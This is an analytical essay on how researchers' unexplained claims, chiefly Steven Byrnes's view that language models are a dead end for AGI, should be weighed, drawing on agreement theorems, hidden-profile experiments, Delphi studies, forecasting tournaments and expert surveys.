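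In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers. In the second of two experiments, participants knew how accurate they and each adviser had been. They still gave their own judgement too much weight, and this hurt them most when the adviser was good. People who dismiss Byrnes because he won't explain his reasons might therefore still partly resist his claim if he did.

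This doesn't mean a listener should always go halfway. In Yaniv's experiments, the advisers were the participants' equals, and every question had a known answer. In the worked example, the listener goes from 50 to 67 per cent after hearing from a researcher who is 95 per cent sure. He covers 37 per cent of the distance between them, which is the right amount given how often such claims come from bad reasons.

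### Whether anyone could know this yet

In 2024, a reader commenting on Byrnes's reply to the AI researcher Dileep George questioned something the worked example takes for granted. The reader thought it unlikely that anyone could know in advance that LLMs would fall short of AGI, or that there was "a thing I could study that should change my mind", but did not think it unlikely that they would fall short. If there was such a thing, the reader wanted to know what it was and study it.

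The reader thought that within a few years, companies might train an LLM with about 10^29 calculations, far more than any model had used at the time. The result might be clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, yet just good enough to invent a better kind of AI within another year or two. It could make up for slow learning by brute force, writing its own practice problems and repeatedly training new versions of itself on them. A better algorithm would do this more efficiently, but companies might be able to afford the waste. The reader saw no way to be confident that this would or wouldn't work before somebody tried.

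Byrnes answered that the question of whether LLMs will scale to AGI takes over too many conversations, and that his post was about what to do if they don't. He said he probably wouldn't discuss the likelihood, because he generally dislikes the topic for "infohazard" reasons. He also said that he doesn't hold his view with the confidence and swagger of sceptics such as Yann LeCun and George, and was more likely to put it as "but, well, who knows, I guess. Shrug." A year later he said flatly "never". A listener who treats the strength of a statement as evidence would get quite different impressions from these two statements.

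The top row of the table assumes that a sound reason exists for a good researcher to find. If the listener gives that only a one in ten chance, whether or not the claim is true, the 20 and 2 per cent shrink to 2 and 0.2. The overall ratio falls to about 0.9, and hearing the claim without the reason leaves him at 48 per cent, roughly where he started. Seeing a sound reason would still take him to 91 per cent, because it would prove that such a reason exists.

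Byrnes's 2026 argument about imitation gave such a reader something to study, but it doesn't cover LLMs that retrain themselves, which the reader had in mind.

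## What forecasters lose when they exchange probabilities without reasons

Public forecasts of AGI usually come from groups. Surveys and forecasting sites collect a number from each of many people and publish the median without their reasons. This loses more information than when a single researcher won't explain her forecast, because the group's numbers can look identical whether its members each have a different piece of the evidence or all have the same piece.

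### Agreeing without learning anything

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning they would give an event the same probability if they had the same information. Each then learns something different and updates rationally. Their new probabilities become common knowledge, so each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two probabilities must then be equal, even if the evidence behind them is quite different.

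Intuitively, a rational person's probability is itself evidence. If Ann says 70 per cent and Bob says 30, each should suspect that the other knows something they don't, and they can't both go on believing that they know more. Aumann accepted that in real life people who respect each other often keep disagreeing, and suggested that each may think the other has made systematic errors in weighing the evidence.

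Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two such people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities and revising them. If each could have made only a finite number of different observations, they agree after a finite number of turns, though they may repeat the same conflicting numbers for arbitrarily many rounds before suddenly agreeing. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, found that something on the order of a hundred yes-or-no answers is enough to make the two very likely to end up within ten percentage points of each other.

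But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that two people who exchange only probabilities may agree on a different answer from the one their combined evidence supports. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins landed differently. Ann can't work this out from her own coin, so she says 50 per cent, and Bob says the same. They already agree, so repeating their probabilities won't change either estimate. If Ann had told Bob how her coin landed, he would have known the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this kind of agreement a false consensus.

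Such cases are rare for ideal reasoners, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved, because a tiny change to the example usually breaks the deadlock. If each coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, Ann says 49 per cent when she has seen heads and 51 when she has seen tails, so Bob can tell from her number which side she saw. This works only if she states the number exactly and Bob knows what she would have said in each case. A LessWrong post reviewing *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that a person who tries to reason like this will probably hear "70 per cent", have no idea what it implies, and get stuck. Someone who gives AGI a 20 per cent chance by 2035 has probably rounded the figure, and nobody has a list of the observations that could have led to it.

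Whether forecasters can trust their agreement depends on how their evidence is related. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that agreement pools everyone's information when each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the outcome is fixed, as with two thermometers whose errors are unrelated. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) has a similar result for evidence with diminishing returns, where each new piece adds less the more people already know. The coins are the opposite, because Bob's coin is useless to anyone who hasn't seen Ann's.

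A theoretical argument about LLMs can work like the coins. Suppose LLMs are a dead end if, and only if, AGI needs a certain operation and LLMs can't perform it. Everyone gives each premise an independent 50 per cent chance, so the dead-end claim starts at 25 per cent. A neuroscientist then establishes the first premise and an engineer the second. Each now gives the claim a 50 per cent chance, and a survey that averages their answers reports 50 per cent, although their findings together prove the claim. Two ideal reasoners could work out that it is true from each other's jump from 25 to 50 per cent, but a survey doesn't record the jump. Byrnes's public case combines two premises of this kind, one about how brains learn and one about what LLMs can't do with their weights fixed.

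### One reason or three

Aumann gave an example in which the hidden fact is how much evidence each person has. Ann and Bob are guessing whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads next, and they consider every possible bias equally likely. Ann says two-thirds, which could mean she has seen one head in one toss or three heads in four. Bob says one-third, which could mean one tail in one toss or three tails in four. If both have made four tosses, their combined evidence supports 50 per cent. If Ann has made one and Bob four, it supports 43 per cent. Aumann remarked that since neither knows what the other's number is based on, each may be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses. Ideal reasoners would eventually agree if they kept exchanging probabilities, but telling each other how many tosses they had made would be much quicker.

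People may also be relying on the same evidence without knowing it. In an example from the LessWrong review, a coin is either 90 per cent likely to land heads or 90 per cent likely to land tails. Someone tosses it twice, and two people each see one of the tosses, chosen at random. Both see heads, so both say there is a 90 per cent chance that the coin favours heads. They should now be 99 per cent sure if they saw different tosses, but stay at 90 if they saw the same one. If they can exchange only probabilities, the best they can do is settle on 94, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

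Suppose three researchers each say that LLMs are a dead end. Any one of these statements alone would double a listener's odds, as in the last section, and raise his probability from 50 to 67 per cent. How probable he should think it after hearing all three depends on their reasons, which they haven't told him.

| What the three researchers know | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener should end at |
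|---|---|---|
| Three separate reasons for the claim, one each | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 89% |
| One reason for the claim, which all three share | 2 | 67% |
| Two reasons for the claim, which all three share, plus a different reason against it known to each | (2 × 2) ÷ (2 × 2 × 2) = ½ | 33% |

The bottom row adapts an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each leans towards guilty, and anyone who treats their opinions as independent becomes more confident of guilt. If they shared what they knew, they would find three facts in the suspect's favour and only two against him. Similarly, three LLM sceptics might have been persuaded by the same two popular arguments, while each knows of a different problem with the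 sceptical view and separately concludes that one problem isn't enough to change their mind.

A listener who hears only the conclusions can still guess about the top two rows. In the last section's invented figures, a researcher gives this unexplained answer 30 per cent of the time if LLMs are a dead end and 15 per cent of the time if they aren't. If LLMs are a dead end, three researchers with separate reasons would all give the answer only 2.7 per cent of the time, but three who share a reason would do so 30 per cent of the time. Unanimity therefore suggests a shared reason. If the listener chose the three before knowing their opinions, and thought a shared reason and separate ones equally likely, he should end up about 68 per cent confident that LLMs are a dead end, barely more than after hearing one researcher. He will therefore be much too cautious whenever the three have separate reasons.

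If three forecasters each answer 67 per cent, their average is 67 per cent, which is right if they share their evidence and much too low if they don't. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) pointed out that each forecaster stays cautious because he knows he might be missing information. The average preserves this caution, even though other members of the group may have that information. One remedy is to extremize the average, or push it away from 50 per cent, for instance by raising its odds to a power. A power of 2 turns 67 per cent into 80, and a power of 3 turns it into 89.

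For the three sceptics, the right extremizing power is 3 if their reasons are separate and 1 if they share one reason. In the bottom row of the table, extremizing makes the forecast worse because the answer is on the other side of 50%. People who forecast elections or wars can choose the power that would have worked best on hundreds of earlier questions. AGI forecasters have no such collection of settled questions, and a power that suits election forecasters needn't suit researchers who may all have read the same few essays. Even a sentence or two of reasoning from each researcher would help show how much their evidence overlaps.

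### What groups do with evidence that only one member has

People can discuss a decision without sharing what matters. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose a student president from three invented candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read the full profiles, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read about all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Each member had a different pair, so together they knew all eight, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

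Stasser and Titus had told everyone that other members might have information they lacked. In one version of the experiment, the partial profiles made B look best to everybody, and support for B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. Members of groups with partial profiles remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, but not significantly more of his bad ones, which they could have learned from each other. Seven of these groups chose A, and in each, at least two members had preferred him from the start.

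Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis also found a correlation of 0.56 between how much of their unshared information groups discussed and how well they decided.

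Because experimenters design these tasks so that the unshared facts reverse the answer, the failure rates don't measure how often real groups go wrong. The tasks are more useful for showing which kind of information matters. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts they all knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Any forecaster can look up the public arguments about LLMs, but a withheld reason is unshared evidence that only the person withholding it can bring into the discussion.

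Hearing conclusions first may also make people worse at using reasons later. In experiments that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave people invented information about what the other members of their group preferred. Of these people, 28 per cent found the best option, compared with 61 per cent of those who heard nothing about preferences. They did worse even when one of the invented preferences was for the best option. In face-to-face groups, 40 per cent succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 per cent if they exchanged preferences first. If forecasters behave similarly, they may consider an argument less carefully when a researcher, like Byrnes, has announced its conclusion years before publishing much of it.

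People's existing opinions also limit what they gain from exchanging reasons. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if their members exchanged every fact, because people give more weight to facts that support their first preference.

### Exchanging reasons in structured groups

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Experts answer anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, usually for several rounds. Aumann mentioned it in 1976 as a practical way of reconciling probabilities. He thought it made sense if the experts were implicitly exchanging information, but not if they simply started from different priors.

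Researchers can therefore run the same process with and without reasons. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, Rowe and Wright (1996) compared forecasters who received no feedback between rounds, forecasters who received statistics on the group's answers, and forecasters who received other people's reasons. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. The larger changes in the other two groups didn't tend to improve accuracy.

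A later experiment by Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) was less encouraging. They asked whether the Delphi process increases accuracy or simply induces consensus, and found that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on people's changes of mind, whether or not the feedback included reasons. Reasons may improve the judgement of people who attend to them, but many apparently go by the majority's opinion.

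Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested face-to-face discussion with a live audience of 5,180 people in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). The audience first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, alone. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five, and each group tried to agree on an answer. The average of four group answers, from twenty people in all, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

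People discussing the Eiffel Tower's height can compare it with buildings they know, and somebody may remember the right figure. AGI forecasters have no comparison that solid. The groups also exchanged numbers as well as reasons, so the result can't be credited to the reasons alone. But it counts against the common view that forecasters should avoid influencing each other. People influenced each other a lot within each group, but the groups stayed independent, so one group's mistake didn't spread to the others.

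### Herding, and people who hear the reasons and stay put

Forecasters' independence matters because persuasive arguments can be wrong. Averages work well when people make unrelated mistakes, which partly cancel out. If a hundred forecasters read the same essay and all move towards its conclusion, their average inherits any error in the essay, and the group looks more certain than it should. A withheld reason can't cause this problem, which is a point in favour of withholding it.

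But bare conclusions can cause herding too. Economists have studied people who choose between two products in turn, each seeing what earlier customers chose but not why. After a few identical choices, a rational customer may ignore her own information and follow the others, and then everyone behind her does the same. Kong and Schoenebeck describe herding as essentially a false consensus about what to do, because the customers have enough information between them to choose better. When forecasters herd around a published argument, a critic can at least find the mistake and correct them all at once, which is impossible when they herd around an unexplained opinion.

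Reasons can also fail to persuade people. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the chances of various catastrophes, first alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with prizes as an incentive. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported that the two groups converged very little on AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

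The tournament is the best available test of whether people will change their minds about AI when they can read each other's reasons, and the result is discouraging. The participants may have started from different priors, in which case Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. They may also have been unable to put much of what convinced them into words, which was Robin Hanson's objection in the last section. Forecasters with settled opinions would probably change their forecasts much less after reading a reason than the listener in the earlier worked example, so disclosing reasons to them is worth less than that example suggests.

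Still, the failure to converge doesn't show that the reasons were worthless. Ann and Bob agreed perfectly about their coins and knew nothing, so accuracy is a better measure of what a group has learned than agreement. In the tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance, and AI experts about 9 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July of that year. Both groups had badly underestimated the progress of language models in mathematics, despite four months of exchanging reasons.

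Disclosure is therefore likely to help most when a reason is new to the people hearing it and they haven't yet made up their minds. An unfamiliar argument about what LLMs lack could change far more than another essay making a familiar point about training data, especially for a funder or an official who has no side to defend. This is also the kind of argument that the person holding it is most likely to consider dangerous.

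Sceptics could give forecasters some of the missing information while keeping the mechanism private. Byrnes and the 2023 commenter who thought AGI would need a different architecture may have the same missing piece in mind, or two different ones. They could compare their reasons privately and announce only whether they overlap. Outsiders would then know whether to count their opinions once or twice, though they still couldn't tell whether either reason was sound.

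## How withheld reasons distort the public dispute over language models

Most people encounter the dead-end claim through news stories, podcasts and forum arguments. A few well-known people do most of the talking there, and unlike in a forecasting tournament, nobody has to exchange reasons.

### Public sceptics stand in for silent ones

Byrnes has listed Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus as his "strange bedfellows". All four publicly doubt that LLMs will become AGI, so people who attack the claim that LLMs are a dead end are often attacking something one of them said. They are strange company for Byrnes partly because LeCun dismisses the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, while Byrnes expects a catastrophe.

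When a new model does something that a famous sceptic said no LLM could do, readers may conclude that all the sceptics were wrong. Byrnes's unpublished argument might imply nothing about that task, but he can't easily make this point without explaining what his argument does imply.

There is little evidence of how often readers reason this way, though sometimes they would be right to. The listener in the earlier worked example thought that about half of all hidden reasons were sound. Suppose he then watches four sceptics publish their reasons, and critics refute all four. If he thinks the silent researcher's reason is of similar quality, he can estimate the chance that it is sound with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts. That gives one in six, so her unexplained claim should move him from 50 per cent to only 51, rather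 than 67 as before. But if sceptics publish their harmless reasons and keep the dangerous ones private, he learns very little about hers from the four failures, and he should stay close to 67.

Readers also make guesses about a speaker who withholds reasons. After Sutskever told Patel that he couldn't discuss the principle behind human learning, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that he had gone silent on the essential point, and that most of what followed assumed superintelligence would arrive. Someone replied that forecasts by Sutskever and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton lack reasoning transparency, meaning that readers can't see what the forecasts rest on, and asked why Sutskever had said 5 to 20 years rather than 5 to 20 months or 50 to 200 years. The reply added that people should disregard the forecast entirely if he was going on a gut feeling. In another discussion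 on the forum, somebody guessed that Sutskever's company had no ideas its rivals lacked, and that secrecy conveniently hid this.

That guess could be right, but readers can't tell from the interview. A summary of the interview on the same forum treated Sutskever's doubts about scaling as damaging to the case for LLMs. Readers can reasonably give more weight to his pessimism about LLMs, which he explained, than to his optimism about a replacement. But his pessimism also depends partly on the unnamed principle, so readers who accept it and reject his optimism are still taking something on trust.

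### What surveys leave out

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people to accompany AAAI (2025), its report by a panel of 24 researchers. As van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. About two-thirds were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. Just over half were in North America.

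The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, reports the answers to a survey question about scaling all current approaches to AI. A forum writer who often cites the figure admits to using the same shorthand. Replacing "all current approaches" with "language models" is mostly harmless, since anyone who doubts all current approaches presumably doubts LLMs too. Leaving out "scaling" matters more, because a respondent may think that bigger versions of today's models won't be enough, but that LLMs with one more good idea would be.

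The same answer could come from someone who thinks the world will run out of text, someone who thinks the next idea is two years away, or someone who thinks AGI is centuries off. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* said that researchers see diminishing returns, and quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticising the vast investments in scaling. Russell contributed to the panel's report, but the reason he gave was his own and may not have been the respondents'.

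One post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that there is "essentially no chance" (well under 0.1 per cent) of AGI within seven years. It cited a survey finding that around three-quarters of AI experts don't think scaling up LLMs will lead to AGI. That result can't support such a low figure, because it concerns whether one method will work and gives no date for AGI. Byrnes, for example, would surely have answered that scaling is "very unlikely" to lead to AGI, yet he thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

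Surveys can also hide the reasons of people who expect AGI soon. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on these grounds. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, two early prophets of a technological singularity, and relied on surveys of experts instead. But Kurzweil and Vinge had influenced those experts, so on this account the surveys brought their arguments back into his book and made them seem scientifically credible. The AAAI figure could give the same credibility to a weak sceptical argument that many academics happen to have read.

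Survey results also don't show why forecasts change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a survey reported in 2018, whose median date for AGI was 2061, with one from 2023, whose median was 2047. The paper calls it an open question whether researchers were responding to real progress or keeping up an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks for reasons as well as forecasts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of participants' explanations to find out why some forecast fast progress and others slow progress. They found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation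 in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Readers can learn much more from the explanations than from a median forecast. But a forecaster who thinks his reason is dangerous can leave it out of his explanation, and his forecast still goes into the average.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter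 after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median of 2047. People who quote the 2050 date tend to leave out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance that a median date implies gives only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

The survey also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the published highlights for AGI contain only probabilities and dates. They don't show how many experts expect LLMs to reach AGI and how many expect something else to. The institute's next survey, which it described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was about the harm AI might do.

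An earlier question from the same panel shows how much can depend on wording. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each description. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. On that reading, a person who thought LLMs were about to stall had no suitable option. Other critics pointed out that the institute had reported these percentages as the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who was certain of slow progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to judge it differently, would have put 25 per cent on the other scenarios. The institute revised its report, according to an update to its forum post *Introducing LEAP*. Critics could find this mistake because the question was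 public, but they cannot check the reasons behind an answer when forecasters withhold them.

### Reasons that travel by conversation

A reason shared in private can also persuade people without anyone else getting to check it. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote that his views on timelines had been "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". His median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau.

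This is one person's account, and nothing in it suggests that any of the four told Demski a secret. Still, the decade he gave in a survey would have depended on the week he answered it. A colleague who trusted his judgement could not have known that his estimate came mostly from his last conversation.

Benson-Tilsen told one opponent to "argue or update", and in 2025 they continued the argument in writing in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Benson-Tilsen began by complaining that he could rarely get people who expect AGI soon to spell out their reasoning. As he reconstructed it, they see AIs succeeding at more and more tasks, and may admit that the same AIs do badly at truly new ones, but still conclude that current research will soon fix this. He called this an enthymeme, an argument with a missing premise, and wanted somebody to state the premise. Readers ask Byrnes to state his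 missing premise too.

Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if language models stopped improving around the human level, since GPT-1 wrote roughly like a child in elementary school, GPT-4 like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski agreed that this invalidated his argument, at least as he had written it.

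Demski then gave a better one. Prediction alone can't take a model much beyond what people write, but companies have added a new kind of training twice in a few years. RLHF raised the limit from what people can write to what they can recognise as good, and RLVR raised it again by letting a program check the answers. Demski expects more changes of this size. He could therefore have told the AAAI that scaling alone was unlikely to produce AGI, while giving AGI better than even odds by 2030.

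Benson-Tilsen also asked why AGI should be much more likely in each of the next five years than in later years. Demski answered that progress currently depends on exponentially growing investment in computing, which can't continue beyond 2030 without something extreme happening. His forecast depends heavily on this premise, which anyone can check against companies' spending, but readers could not have inferred it from "50 per cent by 2029" alone.

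Somebody at a live debate between the two had described how critics name a shortcoming of LLMs, optimists suggest a fix, critics name another, and so on. He argued that at some point the optimists should expect further shortcomings that nobody has named yet. If he is right, listeners should allow for unnamed obstacles whether or not Byrnes has a particular one in mind. Demski replied that AI developers can recover from missing a problem, because they can always try again. He also thought LLMs might become good enough at programming and research to find the remaining fixes themselves.

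Writing everything down didn't produce agreement. Well into the exchange, Benson-Tilsen said he still despaired of resolving their disagreement, and he listed five steps of his reasoning because he couldn't tell which of them Demski rejected. In the comments, Demski counted three probabilities he had given during the debate (60, 50 and 30 per cent).

But readers could now see what the disagreement was about, and some of them improved on the argument. One shared Benson-Tilsen's doubts but thought he had missed the strongest argument, that LLMs were terrible at getting things done. As evidence, this reader cited Claude's failure to run a small vending-machine business sensibly and models' struggles with the children's game *Pokémon*. He promised to give short timelines at least a 75 per cent chance if LLMs started acting competently on their own. Another participant asked what would count.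 Within a few messages, the reader had settled on realistic programming tasks that take a person more than 8 to 16 hours, and said he had already offered to bet on it.

### Evidence that anyone can count

Many people follow AI progress through the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. This gives each model one number, and anyone can plot the numbers and extend the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but said the current rate still suggested a median of three years to AGI.

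Second Thoughts complained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that people were treating METR's original study as confirmation of AGI within five years. In its view, the study showed little about AGI, except that it counted against the most aggressive forecasts. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a benchmark needs tasks a program can mark right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy real work. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is widening.

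People who trusted the trends have done well lately. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly all of them predicted progress that was too slow. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. The public therefore has some reason to rely on trends. But these trends can't settle Byrnes's claim, because it allows for endless improvement at many things. A debate based on trends can't take his argument into account until he publishes it.

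AI companies also hold private evidence, and the part they have shown outsiders counts against the view that language models cannot reach AGI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November 2026 METR reported that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The first reason is probably also Sutskever's, and the second is the one Byrnes gives.

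Many people revised their timelines after METR's report, although one sceptic quoted in Mother Jones objected that it "is missing too much". Zvi Mowshowitz described these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and was puzzled that people had needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. Byrnes's unexplained "never" has had no comparable effect. A number is easier to put into a forecast than a refusal to argue, but METR had also sent people to look at the data, so people may have revised their timelines more because they trusted METR than because it gave a number.

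Withheld reasons could therefore make the public too hopeful or too sceptical about LLMs reaching AGI. Suppose the public starts at 50 per cent on the dead-end claim, like the listener in the worked example, and ignores a researcher who withholds her reason. If her reason is sound, the public's estimate should have been 91 per cent, so the public is 41 points too hopeful about LLMs. If her reason is unsound, the estimate should have been 43 per cent, so the public is 7 points too sceptical. If people instead adopt her own confidence of 95 per cent, they are 4 points too sceptical when her reason is sound and 52 points too sceptical when it isn't.

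With these invented figures, ignoring silent sceptics makes the public too hopeful about LLMs on average if more than about one in seven of the withheld reasons is sound, and too sceptical if fewer are.

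## How an unexplained belief escapes testing

Nobody knows whether more than one in seven of the withheld reasons is sound. People usually find out whether a theory is any good by testing it. Somebody states a mechanism, derives a prediction from it, and says which systems the prediction covers and, if it is a forecast, when it should come true. Then people compare the prediction with what happened, and whoever was wrong changes their mind.

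### A test that people could carry out

Part of Byrnes's published case went through these steps in the discussion beneath *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Byrnes argued that imitation can't pass on the ability to keep learning, giving the example of a network that watches a program teach itself the Atari game *Breakout*. A reader objected, citing a paper in which the imitator seemed to outdo the program it had watched. Byrnes described an experiment that would settle the matter. The recording would stop well before the program reached its best play, and the imitator would train on that recording and then be tested to see whether it went on to score higher than anything in it.

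The reader thought one of the paper's graphs already showed this. Byrnes replied that the graph covered only 31 rounds of play, and that the imitator had probably also learned from later rounds, in which the program did much better. He compared the imitator to someone who beats a video game boss in two tries after watching a friend take twenty. That person has learned how to beat the boss without learning how to learn. The reader agreed that they had misread the graph but still thought, less confidently, that another result in the paper supported them.

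Byrnes has revised his own claims in the same way. In a heading in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he first wrote that an hour of computing used for reinforcement learning should add orders of magnitude less to a model's capabilities than an hour used for imitation. A reader asked why companies would then use a fifth of their computing for it. Byrnes changed the heading to compare only the amount of information, and explained that reinforcement learning makes a small change that companies value a lot.

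A commenter who held a view close to his changed their mind. They had long argued that LLMs can't learn properly from their context window alone, but reported that the obvious implications of this view had "overall harmed my predictive performance". They now leaned towards betting that modest changes, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own work, would be enough.

### Nobody else can derive the predictions

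Only Byrnes can derive predictions from the part of his case that he withholds, and he finds it difficult. In the discussion of the same July 2026 post on imitation and reinforcement learning, he wrote that people can figure things out in a way that LLMs can't and never will, especially over long periods. But he said it was "tricky" to turn this into concrete predictions about what future LLMs will do. He was confident that they couldn't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He leaned towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity even if they didn't need to survive afterwards. Governments mostly have to plan for AI that is more capable than today's chatbots but can't colonise the galaxy.

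Other people might be better than Byrnes at testing his reasons. He works on a different kind of AI, and says he skims the research on making LLMs safe "just enough to know what I don't know". If he stated the mechanism, an engineer who trains LLMs could work out which planned product should fail. A neuroscientist might notice that human brains can't perform the supposedly essential operation either.

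When Byrnes does make a specific prediction, readers can check it, and they quickly find relevant evidence. He wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that an LLM trained on data containing no grammatical language would never produce any, whereas children who aren't exposed to a language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. One reader replied with a 2017 experiment in which AI agents that had seen no language began to send each other symbols with recognisable meanings. It is debatable whether that counts as grammar, and the agents were far simpler than today's LLMs.

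People also need to know the mechanism in order to interpret results. Researchers at Nvidia claimed that enough reinforcement learning lets a model find entirely new ways to solve problems. Byrnes wasn't convinced. If a problem takes twenty correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises that rate to 95 per cent, the model will succeed 36 per cent of the time. This looks like a new ability to an outsider, but the model could already do each step some of the time. Without the rest of Byrnes's case, nobody can tell which of LLMs' apparently new abilities he would explain this way.

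In 2023, a reader asked what his view predicted for GPT-5, which did not exist yet, and his reply contained no forecast. The closest thing to a dated prediction in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* was that transformative AI wouldn't arrive in 2023, and probably not in 2024. He was right, but nearly everyone who expected LLMs to become transformative eventually was right about this too, so it is little evidence for his view over theirs.

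### Which systems the claim covers

LLMs have changed a lot since Byrnes first said they would fall short of AGI. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pre-training. OpenAI scaled up pre-training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. Companies have since turned to training pre-trained models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

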